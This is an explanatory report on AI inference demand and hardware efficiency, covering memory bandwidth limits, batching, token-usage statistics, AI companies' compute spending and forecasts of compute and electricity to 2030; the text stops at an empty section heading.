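# AI Inference Demand and Hardware Efficiency: Custom Accelerators, Optical Links and Control of Compute

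## How AI models run on chips

AI inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or computer code. Most of it takes place in data centres, on chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Training, the earlier process that creates the model, happens once for a given model, but inference happens each time somebody uses it, so the cost of inference rises with use. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, expect inference for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, to become the main work of AI data centres. Cloud companies are designing their own chips for this work, and engineers are replacing some of the copper wiring between chips with links that carry data as light. Both changes could make computation cheaper. How much cheaper it becomes, and who ends up controlling it, depends a good deal on which operations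 take up a chip's time while it processes a request.

### Tokens, weights and the stored context

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed during inference. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore usually takes about 1,000 passes through the model, as described in *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

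Done naively, each pass would process the whole text again from the beginning. The waste is avoidable because of the way a model looks back. In each layer an operation called attention compares the newest token with all the earlier ones, and for this it needs two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a "key" and a "value". The system computes these once and keeps them in memory. Engineers call the result the KV cache; "stored context" is a plainer name. Its size in bytes is

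2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values, and a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, work this out for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. With 4,000 tokens of text the stored context takes 1.3 gigabytes, and with 128,000 tokens it takes 42.9, against 140 for the weights. Larger models need more: Llama 3.1 405B adds about 500 kilobytes for every token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). And each user's conversation needs its own.

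### One request from prompt to answer

Two speeds matter for a chip running a model. One is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second, and the other is its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read from memory per second. A chip can calculate and read at the same time, so to a first approximation the slower job sets the pace:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

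According to Patel and Singh, Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. That is about 295 operations for each byte read, so a task that requires fewer leaves some of the chip's arithmetic hardware idle.

Arithmetic speed limits prefill, the first stage of a request. The chip reads the whole input in parallel, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token. Each weight takes up two bytes at 16 bits and requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so an input of 1,000 tokens yields about 1,000 operations per byte, well above the threshold at which arithmetic becomes the limit. Prefill fills the stored context and produces the first token of the answer.

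Decode then writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The chip must fetch the weights again for every new token, and with a single user each fetch serves just that token. The chip therefore does one operation per byte fetched, while an H100 needs 295 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. It also has to reread the stored context at every step. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* illustrates the limit with an H100, which takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory once. A model that filled the memory could therefore give a user at most 42 tokens a second, even if the chip's arithmetic were faster.

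In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates how long a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips takes to run Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights. A user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. In theory, prefill needs about one millisecond of arithmetic. Decode needs half a millisecond or less, but the rack must also read 500 gigabytes of weights once for each output token, which takes 868 milliseconds in total at 576 terabytes per second.

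The comparison overstates how much of the model must be read at each step for a user who has the rack alone. Kimi is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token uses only a small part of the model, here 32 billion of its trillion weights. With about a hundred users, their tokens together use nearly every part at each step, so nearly all the weights must be read.

Because the two stages strain different parts of the hardware, data centres commonly run them on separate machines, as *HyPAIC* (2026) notes, and send the stored context from one to the other. In a lecture, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, pointed out that providers charge three to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and took this as a sign of how tightly memory limits decode (Solmaz, 2026, *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*).

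### Serving many users at once

Batching reduces the time a chip's arithmetic units sit idle. The chip fetches a weight and applies it to one token from each of many users before fetching the next, so the users share the reading time. In Epoch AI's example, 868 milliseconds of weight reading works out to 8.7 milliseconds per user for 100 users and about 1.1 for 800. At around 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding more users only slows everyone down. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, that point drops to 130 users because attention over a long text takes more arithmetic.

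Batching doesn't save any work on the stored context, because each conversation has its own. How To Scale Your Model calculates the effect for Llama 2 13B, a small, older model, on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context per user. The last column shows what the results would be if the stored context were one-fifth the size.

| Users in the batch | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second, all users | The same, with a smaller stored context |
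|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 201 | 240 |
| 8 | 12 | 659 | 1,429 |
| 16 | 20 | 788 | 2,212 |
| 64 | 69 | 923 | 3,757 |
| 240 | 249 | 964 | 4,529 |

In the original design, going from one user to 240 raises total output less than fivefold and cuts each user's speed from 201 tokens a second to four. Batches of more than about 16 users are hypothetical, because the eight chips don't have enough memory for them. Shrinking the stored context increases total output, speed per user and the number of users that fit in memory. Later Llama models shrink it by having several attention heads share one set of keys and values.

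Pope compares a batch of requests to a train that leaves about every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. A request that misses one batch waits for the next. A batch costs the same to run however many requests it holds, so by Pope's estimate a token produced for a single user can cost up to a thousand times as much as one from a full batch. Smaller batches run faster but split the cost among fewer users, which is why some providers can offer a "fast mode" at about 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. Busy services can fill their batches more easily, but this advantage may be modest. Pope estimates that an economical batch for one rack is roughly 2,000 simultaneous requests, about a thousandth of the traffic of Google's Gemini, and considers that within reach of any serious provider.

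### Inside a data centre

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Its calculating circuits sit next to a small amount of very fast on-chip memory. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit around the chip in the same package and hold the weights and the stored context. The server's ordinary memory is larger but much slower. *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, which uses Amazon's Trainium chip as its example, describes this memory as a staging area for data on its way to the accelerator.

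HBM bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. Recent chips only partly follow this trend. Patel and Singh's specifications imply that the ratio of 16-bit arithmetic speed to bandwidth nearly doubled from 156 operations per byte for Nvidia's A100 of 2020 to 295 for the H100, then stayed about the same, at 281, for the newer B200.

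The largest models do not fit on one chip, so several chips each hold a part and exchange results at every layer. A scale-up network connects them with links fast enough for the group to act as one chip. The chips read their shares of the weights simultaneously, so their bandwidths add up. In Epoch AI's example, 72 chips at eight terabytes per second each give a total of 576 terabytes per second. Nvidia's groups grew from eight chips in the H100's generation to 72 in Blackwell. A separate scale-out network joins servers and racks across the building. It is typically about eight times slower, according to Pope, so operators try to keep each request inside one group and use the slower network to spread users over many copies of the model. Larger groups would help, but rack space for cables is limited, and each added chip adds weight and heat.

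A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a programmable parallel processor sold to many customers for many kinds of work. A company that designs a custom accelerator, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, gives up some of that flexibility to fit the chip to its own workloads.

An optical interconnect carries data between chips or racks as light, while the chips still calculate electronically. Optical computing is a different technology that uses light for the calculation itself. Patel and Singh judge that it is not yet ready for production use on the largest models.

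An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use power. The purchase price of the chips is also only part of a data centre's capital cost.

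### The H100-equivalent

Companies own many kinds of chip, and adding them up requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million.

Epoch AI calls the unit an "imperfect proxy". Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one unit because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but during decode it can serve more users, and serve them sooner, because it reads memory 43 per cent faster and holds 141 gigabytes where the H100 holds 80. Peak speed also leaves out the effects of software and the links between chips. AMD's MI300X has a nominal speed of 1,307 trillion operations per second, but an independent test that Patel and Singh cite measured about 620, which they attribute to immature software. Even well-supported hardware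 falls short of its specifications. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips and estimated that they reached 65 per cent of peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of peak bandwidth. Zhao and Liu describe a coding agent whose context grows to 300,000 tokens or more, which can fill the memory before the chip reaches its limit on arithmetic speed or bandwidth.

H100-equivalents omit factors that can change a growth rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are a reasonable way to compare who owns how much hardware, but they are only a starting point for estimating how many tokens that hardware can produce.

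### Growth rates and an accounting identity

Sources give growth sometimes as a yearly factor and sometimes as a doubling time. For a quantity that multiplies by *g* each year,

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Here ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 2.5 is 0.916, so the doubling time is 9.1 months. The figure describes the flow of new chips; the total stock in use can grow at a different rate.

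Money, chips and tokens are linked by two lines of arithmetic:

spending × performance per dollar = computing power

computing power × share usefully employed ÷ computation per token = tokens per second

Performance per dollar means a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its purchase price. Computation per token is about two operations for each weight used to process the token, plus the operations for attention.

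Suppose a company spends $3 million on 100 H100s at $30,000 each. Their combined peak is about 99,000 trillion operations per second. Llama 3 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, so if 30 per cent of that peak goes to useful work, the chips process about 212,000 tokens a second. If each copy of the model instead served one user at a time, memory bandwidth would limit useful work to about 1/295 of the peak, and the same chips would process about 2,400 tokens a second. The identity has no separate term for memory bandwidth because the share of peak doing useful work already reflects its effect.

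Since the terms multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. If spending doubles in a year and performance per dollar rises by a third, computing power grows about 2.7-fold. Token output grows by the same factor if the useful share and the computation per token stay the same. If the computation per token also halves, token output grows more than fivefold.

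## How much inference people and companies use

Spending, hardware and efficiency determine how many tokens the world can produce. How many it wants is harder to establish, because writers on AI use the word "demand" for four different quantities:

- tokens served, the number that providers' machines read and write
- compute used, the chip time behind those tokens
- money spent, either by customers on AI services or by AI companies on computing power
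- the number of tokens customers would buy at a fixed price from a fixed model

The number of users, token use, spending and hardware needs don't always change together, even for a single customer. Suppose a company buys two billion tokens a month for a customer-service assistant, and the same number of people keep asking it the same questions. If the company switches to a smaller model that answers just as well at a fifth of the price per token, it uses as many tokens as before, but its bill drops by 80 per cent and the provider needs less hardware. If it then turns on a reasoning mode, in which the model writes hidden intermediate steps before it answers, its token use might quadruple and its bill rise to 80 per cent of the original.

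Economists use "demand" to mean how much customers would buy at a given price, which nobody observes directly. It is hard to estimate because prices and models change every few months. Tracking a single model's usage doesn't help, because customers switch when a better one comes out, even if their demand for AI is growing.

Chip shortages also make usage figures understate demand, because providers can report only the tokens they served. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), told investors in July that the company was still "supply constrained" (*Q2 2026 earnings call*). According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), even capital spending of nearly $700 billion by the largest cloud companies in 2026 would not buy enough computing power to meet full demand. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut usage quotas at peak hours and rewarded customers for working off-peak. Rijo (2026),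 in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google has limited free accounts to Flash-Lite since 9 October, removing their access to the Flash and Pro models.

Growth in tokens served reflects growth in demand at a fixed price and model, the extra use that lower prices and better models bring, and changes in the share of demand that providers can meet. If tokens served rise sixfold in a year and lower prices alone would have doubled use, the other factors account for a threefold rise.

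### Google's token count

Google has published totals for all its products since 2024. The figures below come from Pichai (2026), *I/O 2026*, and Google's October 2025 earnings remarks. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

| Announced | Tokens per month | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion | 49-fold |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | |
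| October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion | more than 20-fold |
| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion | 6.7-fold |

The doubling time has lengthened from about two months to more than four. The 49-fold rise started from a very low base because Google had just begun putting AI summaries at the top of its search results. Growth has also slowed within the last year. The total rose 2.5-fold in the seven months from October 2025 to May 2026, which would be about 4.7-fold over a full year at the same pace.

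More recent figures cover only Google's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. In Rijo's quarterly series, the API processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then 10, 16, 22 and nearly 32 billion in the next four quarters, a rise of about 4.5-fold in a year. At the latest rate, it processes almost 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, slightly more than all of Google's products together did in October 2025. Most of this traffic comes from businesses that pay by the token, so it is a better guide to what customers will buy than a total that includes free search summaries.

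Epoch AI estimates that token demand is growing roughly 10-fold a year, based on Google's totals and a worldwide estimate. Google's own totals are now growing more slowly than that. Customer demand may be growing more slowly, or Google may lack the chips to meet it. Pichai's remark about supply suggests a chip shortage, as does the API series, which has grown by roughly 40 to 60 per cent every quarter with no clear downward trend.

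### What a token count measures

The news site The Decoder, in *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, argued that the total mostly measures computing effort. It suspected that the spread of reasoning models was the main cause of the high count, and cited an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. It also noted that Google does not separate text from images, audio and video. On this view, token counts can rise sharply while people use AI about as much as before.

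That may explain a good part of the growth up to 2025, but it explains less of the growth after that. Pichai reported that daily requests to the Gemini app rose more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while its users grew from 400 million to over 900 million. Google's token total rose 6.7-fold over the same period. The app is only one of Google's many products, but people were clearly using it much more.

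Hidden reasoning also uses chips, and business customers pay for it. A measure of computing effort would help in estimating how much hardware AI needs. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, reach more than 2.5 billion people a month. Google decides when to show them, so their tokens use chips without anyone having chosen to buy them. Google's own programmers add a smaller amount. In May their tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day, about 3 per cent of the company's total.

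Repeated input causes more trouble, and coding agents produce a lot of it. At each step, an agent reads everything so far, including the result of its last command, and writes the next command. Suppose it starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500. Over 50 steps, the model writes 25,000 tokens. Its inputs add up to 3.45 million tokens, but only about 118,000 of these are distinct text, and the other 97 per cent are tokens it has already read.

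A provider that keeps the stored context between steps doesn't have to process the old text again. Prefill then covers only the new tokens, about one twenty-ninth of the count. Decode still reads the stored context from memory, but a reread token takes far less work than a new one. Token counts can therefore overstate computing effort, which is a more serious problem than the one The Decoder raised. They can also exaggerate growth. If the agent's task doubles to 100 steps, the model writes twice as much, but its input rises 3.4-fold, to 11.9 million tokens. Some of the recent growth in token counts probably reflects a move to longer tasks, but Google publishes only a single total, so outsiders can't tell how much.

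How much useful work comes out at the end is yet another question. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unattended, the effects shrank at each stage of production:

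| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks in reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort. In the four app marketplaces they studied, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Their data leave out software that companies write for internal use, where many coding agents work, and they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

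Companies use tokens to write code, so token use probably follows the top rows of the table more closely than the bottom one. Companies may keep buying tokens anyway, but a finance department that counts finished products will see a much smaller return than one that counts code. Budgets are already under strain. Pichai said in May that many companies were running through their annual token allowance.

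### Estimates for the whole world

Epoch AI reports that Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates worldwide use at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about five billion a second. That is four times Google's traffic, and it too has grown about 10-fold a year.

Epoch AI also tried estimating usage from the heaviest users. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy about five million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, if each request has 25,000 tokens of input for 1,000 of output and 80 per cent of the input is reread at a lower price. It would buy 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which comes to roughly a million output tokens per person per day.

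The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47 per cent of developers in a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow used AI daily. If that share holds worldwide, about 14 million engineers use AI daily. They would need about 200 million output tokens a second if they all used AI as much as Meta's staff, or four billion if they all spent Apple's maximum on Kimi.

The twentyfold range comes largely from the choice of company and model. Apple's figure is a cap that few engineers may reach. Meta's is an average over all employees, including those who never write code, so its engineers probably use more. The result can't be compared directly with Exponential View's total, because it counts only output tokens and the total very likely includes input as well. Counting both, 14 million programmers at Meta's rate would use nearly four billion tokens a second, not far below Exponential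 View's figure for all AI use worldwide. Either that figure is too low or most programmers who use AI every day use much less of it than people at Meta do. The gap leaves a lot of room for growth, provided other employers will pay for it.

### What customers and AI companies spend

Unlike token counts, revenue shows what people will pay for, but it leaves out everyone who uses a free service. *An update on AI’s most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) adds together the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers switching between the two do not affect the total. That total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, but its growth slowed and it returned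 to an operating loss.

The companies' spending on computing power has grown at a similar pace. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Neither rate translates directly into computing power. The Chinese business site TMTPost reports in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* that Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which costs far more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. Compute and infrastructure took 58 per cent of revenue that quarter, up from 48 per cent in the second. A company that pays this much extra is short of chips, and its spending rises faster than its capacity.

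Better hardware lets computing power grow faster than spending or electricity use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Epoch AI expects spending and power growth on that scale to bring about four times the computing power, because each generation of chips does more per dollar and per watt. That estimate is consistent with OpenAI's past growth. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), that threefold yearly growth in power corresponds to roughly fourfold yearly growth in H100-equivalents, from 103,000 to 1.7 million over the two years.

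### How much of the computing is inference

Those totals include research and training. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to serving users or the final training runs of released models. Other developers also use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI compared the research spending in their stock-market filings with the cost of training the models they released about a quarter later, because companies spend the money months before they release a model.

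By 2025 OpenAI was using about half its computing power for inference and half for research and training. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on computing for research and training, and Epoch AI infers another $2.7 billion for inference from a gross margin of 40 per cent on revenue of $4.5 billion. That would make inference about 40 per cent of its computing spending, or a little less if the cost of serving customers included anything besides computing.

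Any increase in inference's share of OpenAI's computing power means that inference grew faster than the total. For example, if inference had taken a third of the total in 2024 (an illustrative figure) and half in 2025, while the total quadrupled, the amount used for inference would have grown sixfold.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the system adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The model runs during each attempt just as it does for a customer. Companies count this as training because it changes the model, but much of the hardware is doing inference.

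When a model trains on its own attempts, writing them can take a larger share of the time than of the operations. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight. Learning from it takes about six, because the system must also work out how each weight should change. Writing therefore accounts for a quarter of the operations, but memory limits the speed of decoding. If the chips reach only 10 per cent of their peak speed while the model writes and 40 per cent while it learns, writing takes 57 per cent of the time. A chip that decodes cheaply would therefore be useful for much of what companies call training.

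Computing power also moves easily from one use to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments in August. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, and researchers used about 85 per cent of the freed chips for other models.

AI companies' own use of their models is just as hard to classify. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. For each eight-hour day of human work in the research organisation, agents ran for about 25 hours. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median as close to zero in February, around $150 in June and about $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got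 access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that researchers' spending has recently doubled about once a month.

At that rate it would multiply by about 4,000 in a year, so the pace cannot last long. The dollar figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, so a switch to a more expensive model raises them even if token use stays flat. The researchers' use gives some idea of how much inference skilled people want when they have the newest model and someone else pays for it, which is very different from how much a typical company would buy at list price.

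## Forecasts of inference and training compute to 2030

Companies that build data centres and power lines have to estimate years ahead how much computing customers will want, and a few months of doubling at OpenAI are too little evidence for a forecast to 2030. Existing forecasts differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they count different things.

### Three ways to make a forecast

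The simplest method is to extrapolate past growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study for Google DeepMind, does this for training. The computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI continues the trend unless it finds an obvious reason for a break. Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the growth, here mostly investors' willingness to pay, will continue. The starting point also matters a great deal. In one calculation, Epoch AI starts with 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity for AI in 2023, doubles it every year and arrives at 640 TWh in 2030. That is only six doublings, and the seven years from 2023 to 2030 would give 1,280 TWh.

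Another forecasting method is to add up the projects that companies have announced. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks large sites, including their planned stages, using satellite images and building permits. The total is right only if the projects open on time and at full size, have the chips and electricity they need, and are each counted once. This method also covers later years less completely, because a site that opens in 2030 may not have been announced yet.

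A forecaster can instead build the total from its parts, multiplying users by tasks per user and by the energy or computation per task. This can capture changes in behaviour that a trend line misses, but errors in the estimates also multiply. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, calculates that if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of data centres' consumption. Video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query. If one query in a hundred used a thousand times as much, the 4 TWh would become about 44 TWh. The energy needed for a given task has also been falling at least tenfold a year, so a forecast whose efficiency estimate is off by one year's progress can be wrong by a factor of ten.

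### What the forecasts project

If Epoch AI's trend continues, the largest training runs in 2030 will use about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, a thousand times as many as the largest in 2025, and draw about 10 gigawatts. The power drawn by the largest runs has grown 2.1-fold a year, more slowly than their compute, because chips do more per watt and runs have become longer. In a separate white paper, Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. AI data centres in the United States had about 5 gigawatts of capacity when that paper came out in 2025 and could have more than 50 by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

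Large developers have reportedly used 60 to 80 per cent of their computing for inference. Epoch AI expects inference and training to grow together and stay roughly in balance, because each can substitute for the other. Training a model with ten times the computing can cut the computing needed for answers of the same quality about tenfold. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could therefore get the same results with 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. Under this rule, extra customers don't change the best split, because they also increase the savings from a better-trained model. But the rule fails when additional training no longer reduces the computing needed for inference, and it doesn't apply to companies that run models somebody else trained and published. Inference could therefore take most of the world's AI computing even if frontier developers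 split theirs fairly evenly.

Some of these trends conflict around 2030. *AI in 2030* projects that the world's installed computing power will grow 2.3-fold a year, while the compute used for a single frontier training run will grow four- to fivefold. In 2025 one such run occupied about 2.5 per cent of the world's capacity. If runs don't get longer, one in 2030 would occupy 40 per cent of capacity at fourfold annual growth and more than all of it at fivefold growth.

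According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. If their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would have around 80 per cent within five years, and after that they could grow little faster than chip production.

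The IEA projects much slower growth. It counts all data centres, including those that do no AI work, and expects equipment shortages to hold back construction. It projects that data centres' electricity consumption will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or from an average draw of 55 gigawatts to 108. The forecast has barely changed since April 2025, when *Energy demand from AI* gave 945 TWh. In November 2026 the agency still thought demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA projects that consumption at AI-focused data centres will triple from 2025 to 2030, growing about 25 per cent a year, half the rate of 2025.

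AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, is more aggressive. It models how a leading developer would use its chips, including for automated research, and projects that AI will draw 60 gigawatts worldwide by December 2027. Under the IEA's projection, all data centres would draw an average of about 72 gigawatts that year.

Forecasts of when inference overtakes training differ by eight years. Futurum (2026), which measures spending on AI platforms, puts the crossover in 2025. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads*, which measures power in all data centres, forecasts that inference will take the larger share by 2030, after growing 35 per cent a year. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026), which covers only external cloud workloads, puts the crossover in 2033.

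| Forecast | What it counts | Gigawatts | Growth per year | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Largest training run | about 10 in 2030 | 2.1-fold | none |
| Epoch AI with EPRI | Largest training run | 4–16 in 2030 | 2.2-fold | none |
| The same, via Modern Power Systems | US AI capacity | over 50 by 2030 | about 1.6-fold | not given |
| Epoch AI | Electricity for all AI | average of 36–73 in 2030 | 1.6- to 2-fold | 60–80% at large developers |
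| AI 2027 | Power for all AI | 60 in December 2027 | not given | not given |
| OpenAI's plan, via Epoch AI | One company's data centres | about 12 in 2027 | 2.5-fold | about half in 2025 |
| IEA | Electricity for all data centres | average of 108 in 2030 | 1.14-fold | not given |
| McKinsey | Inference in all data centres | not given | 1.35-fold | over half of AI in 2030 |
| ABI Research | AI work for outside cloud customers | over 80 in 2035 | not given | about 56% in 2035 |
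| Futurum | Spending on AI platforms | not applicable | not given | 72% in 2030 |

Some of the gigawatt figures in the table are capacity, the most a site can draw, and others are averages over a year. EPRI and Epoch AI's figure for the United States implies 45 gigawatts of new capacity. If those sites drew 70 per cent of that on average, they would make up three-fifths of the worldwide increase that the IEA expects from data centres of every kind. The two forecasts are just about compatible, but only if American AI sites account for most of the growth.

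Growth in electrical power also understates growth in computing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten, which implies about 40 per cent more computing per watt each year. At that rate, McKinsey's 35 per cent annual growth in power for inference would nearly double the computing each year, still well short of recent growth in token use.

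### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of total computing power and electricity use have mostly been accurate or too low. *AI in 2030* forecast that installed computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year, but Epoch AI later estimated that it tripled in 2025. The IEA correctly projected that data centres' electricity use would grow by 17 per cent in 2025. That was easier to predict, because the projection was for only a year ahead and ordinary data centres, which grow more slowly, make up much of the total.

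*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of leading systems had grown 2.5-fold a year. Continuing that trend from the 200,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 1 in February 2025 gives about 640,000 by late May 2026. Epoch AI has since recorded 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site, so the extrapolation was about 15 per cent too low. Starting instead from the August 2024 record of 80,000 gives only about 410,000. The comparison is rough because a site can hold more than one supercomputer.

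Analysts underestimated spending too. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc (2025) reported a prevailing forecast that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would together make more than $600 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, 36 per cent more than in 2025. By July 2026, FactSet (2026) expected the same five to spend more than $690 billion, a rise of about 56 per cent from 2025. Epoch AI's trend-based projection was more accurate. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, in line with that projection.

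Individual sites have tended to fall short of forecasts. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that xAI's Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It was right about which site would lead, but by June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have only 1.1 million in July. It also forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater would open its first phase in March 2026 and be fully operational by September 2027, with about 5 million H100-equivalents. Fairwater's Wisconsin campus was running 450,000 by mid-April 2026, close to schedule, but Epoch AI's June list had no site anywhere above 2 million before November 2027.

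A delay at one site affects a forecast of total compute less than it affects a company whose plans depend on that site, because the total includes other sites that open in the meantime.

### Announced projects and double ordering

Announcements are also a poor guide to total demand because several of them can describe the same demand. A developer that needs one gigawatt but doesn't know which utility can supply it first might apply to three, intending to build wherever it gets a connection. Together, the utilities would then record three gigawatts of expected demand. If an AI company and its cloud provider each announce the site as part of their own expansion, a careless count can also double the figure.

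Scarcity makes this worse because it gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. A buyer who needs 100 chips and expects to receive half of any order has a reason to order 200. The supplier's order book then grows even if nobody's needs have changed. When supply catches up, buyers cancel the surplus, and orders can fall by half while use keeps rising. A supplier that built factories to match the order book would have built too many.

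Data centre developers often request larger grid connections than they need at first and fill the buildings with servers gradually, according to the IEA. The agency also warns that not all projects now planned will go ahead. Planned projects can be a long way from operating. Epoch AI's June 2026 list included eight sites for Stargate, the building programme that OpenAI runs with Oracle, SoftBank and other partners, but only the one in Abilene, Texas, had any computing power in operation.

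Counting sites from satellite images removes most of the duplicates, because each building has only one location. Later stages are still uncertain; the figures for Fairwater, for example, were revised.

### Power and construction time

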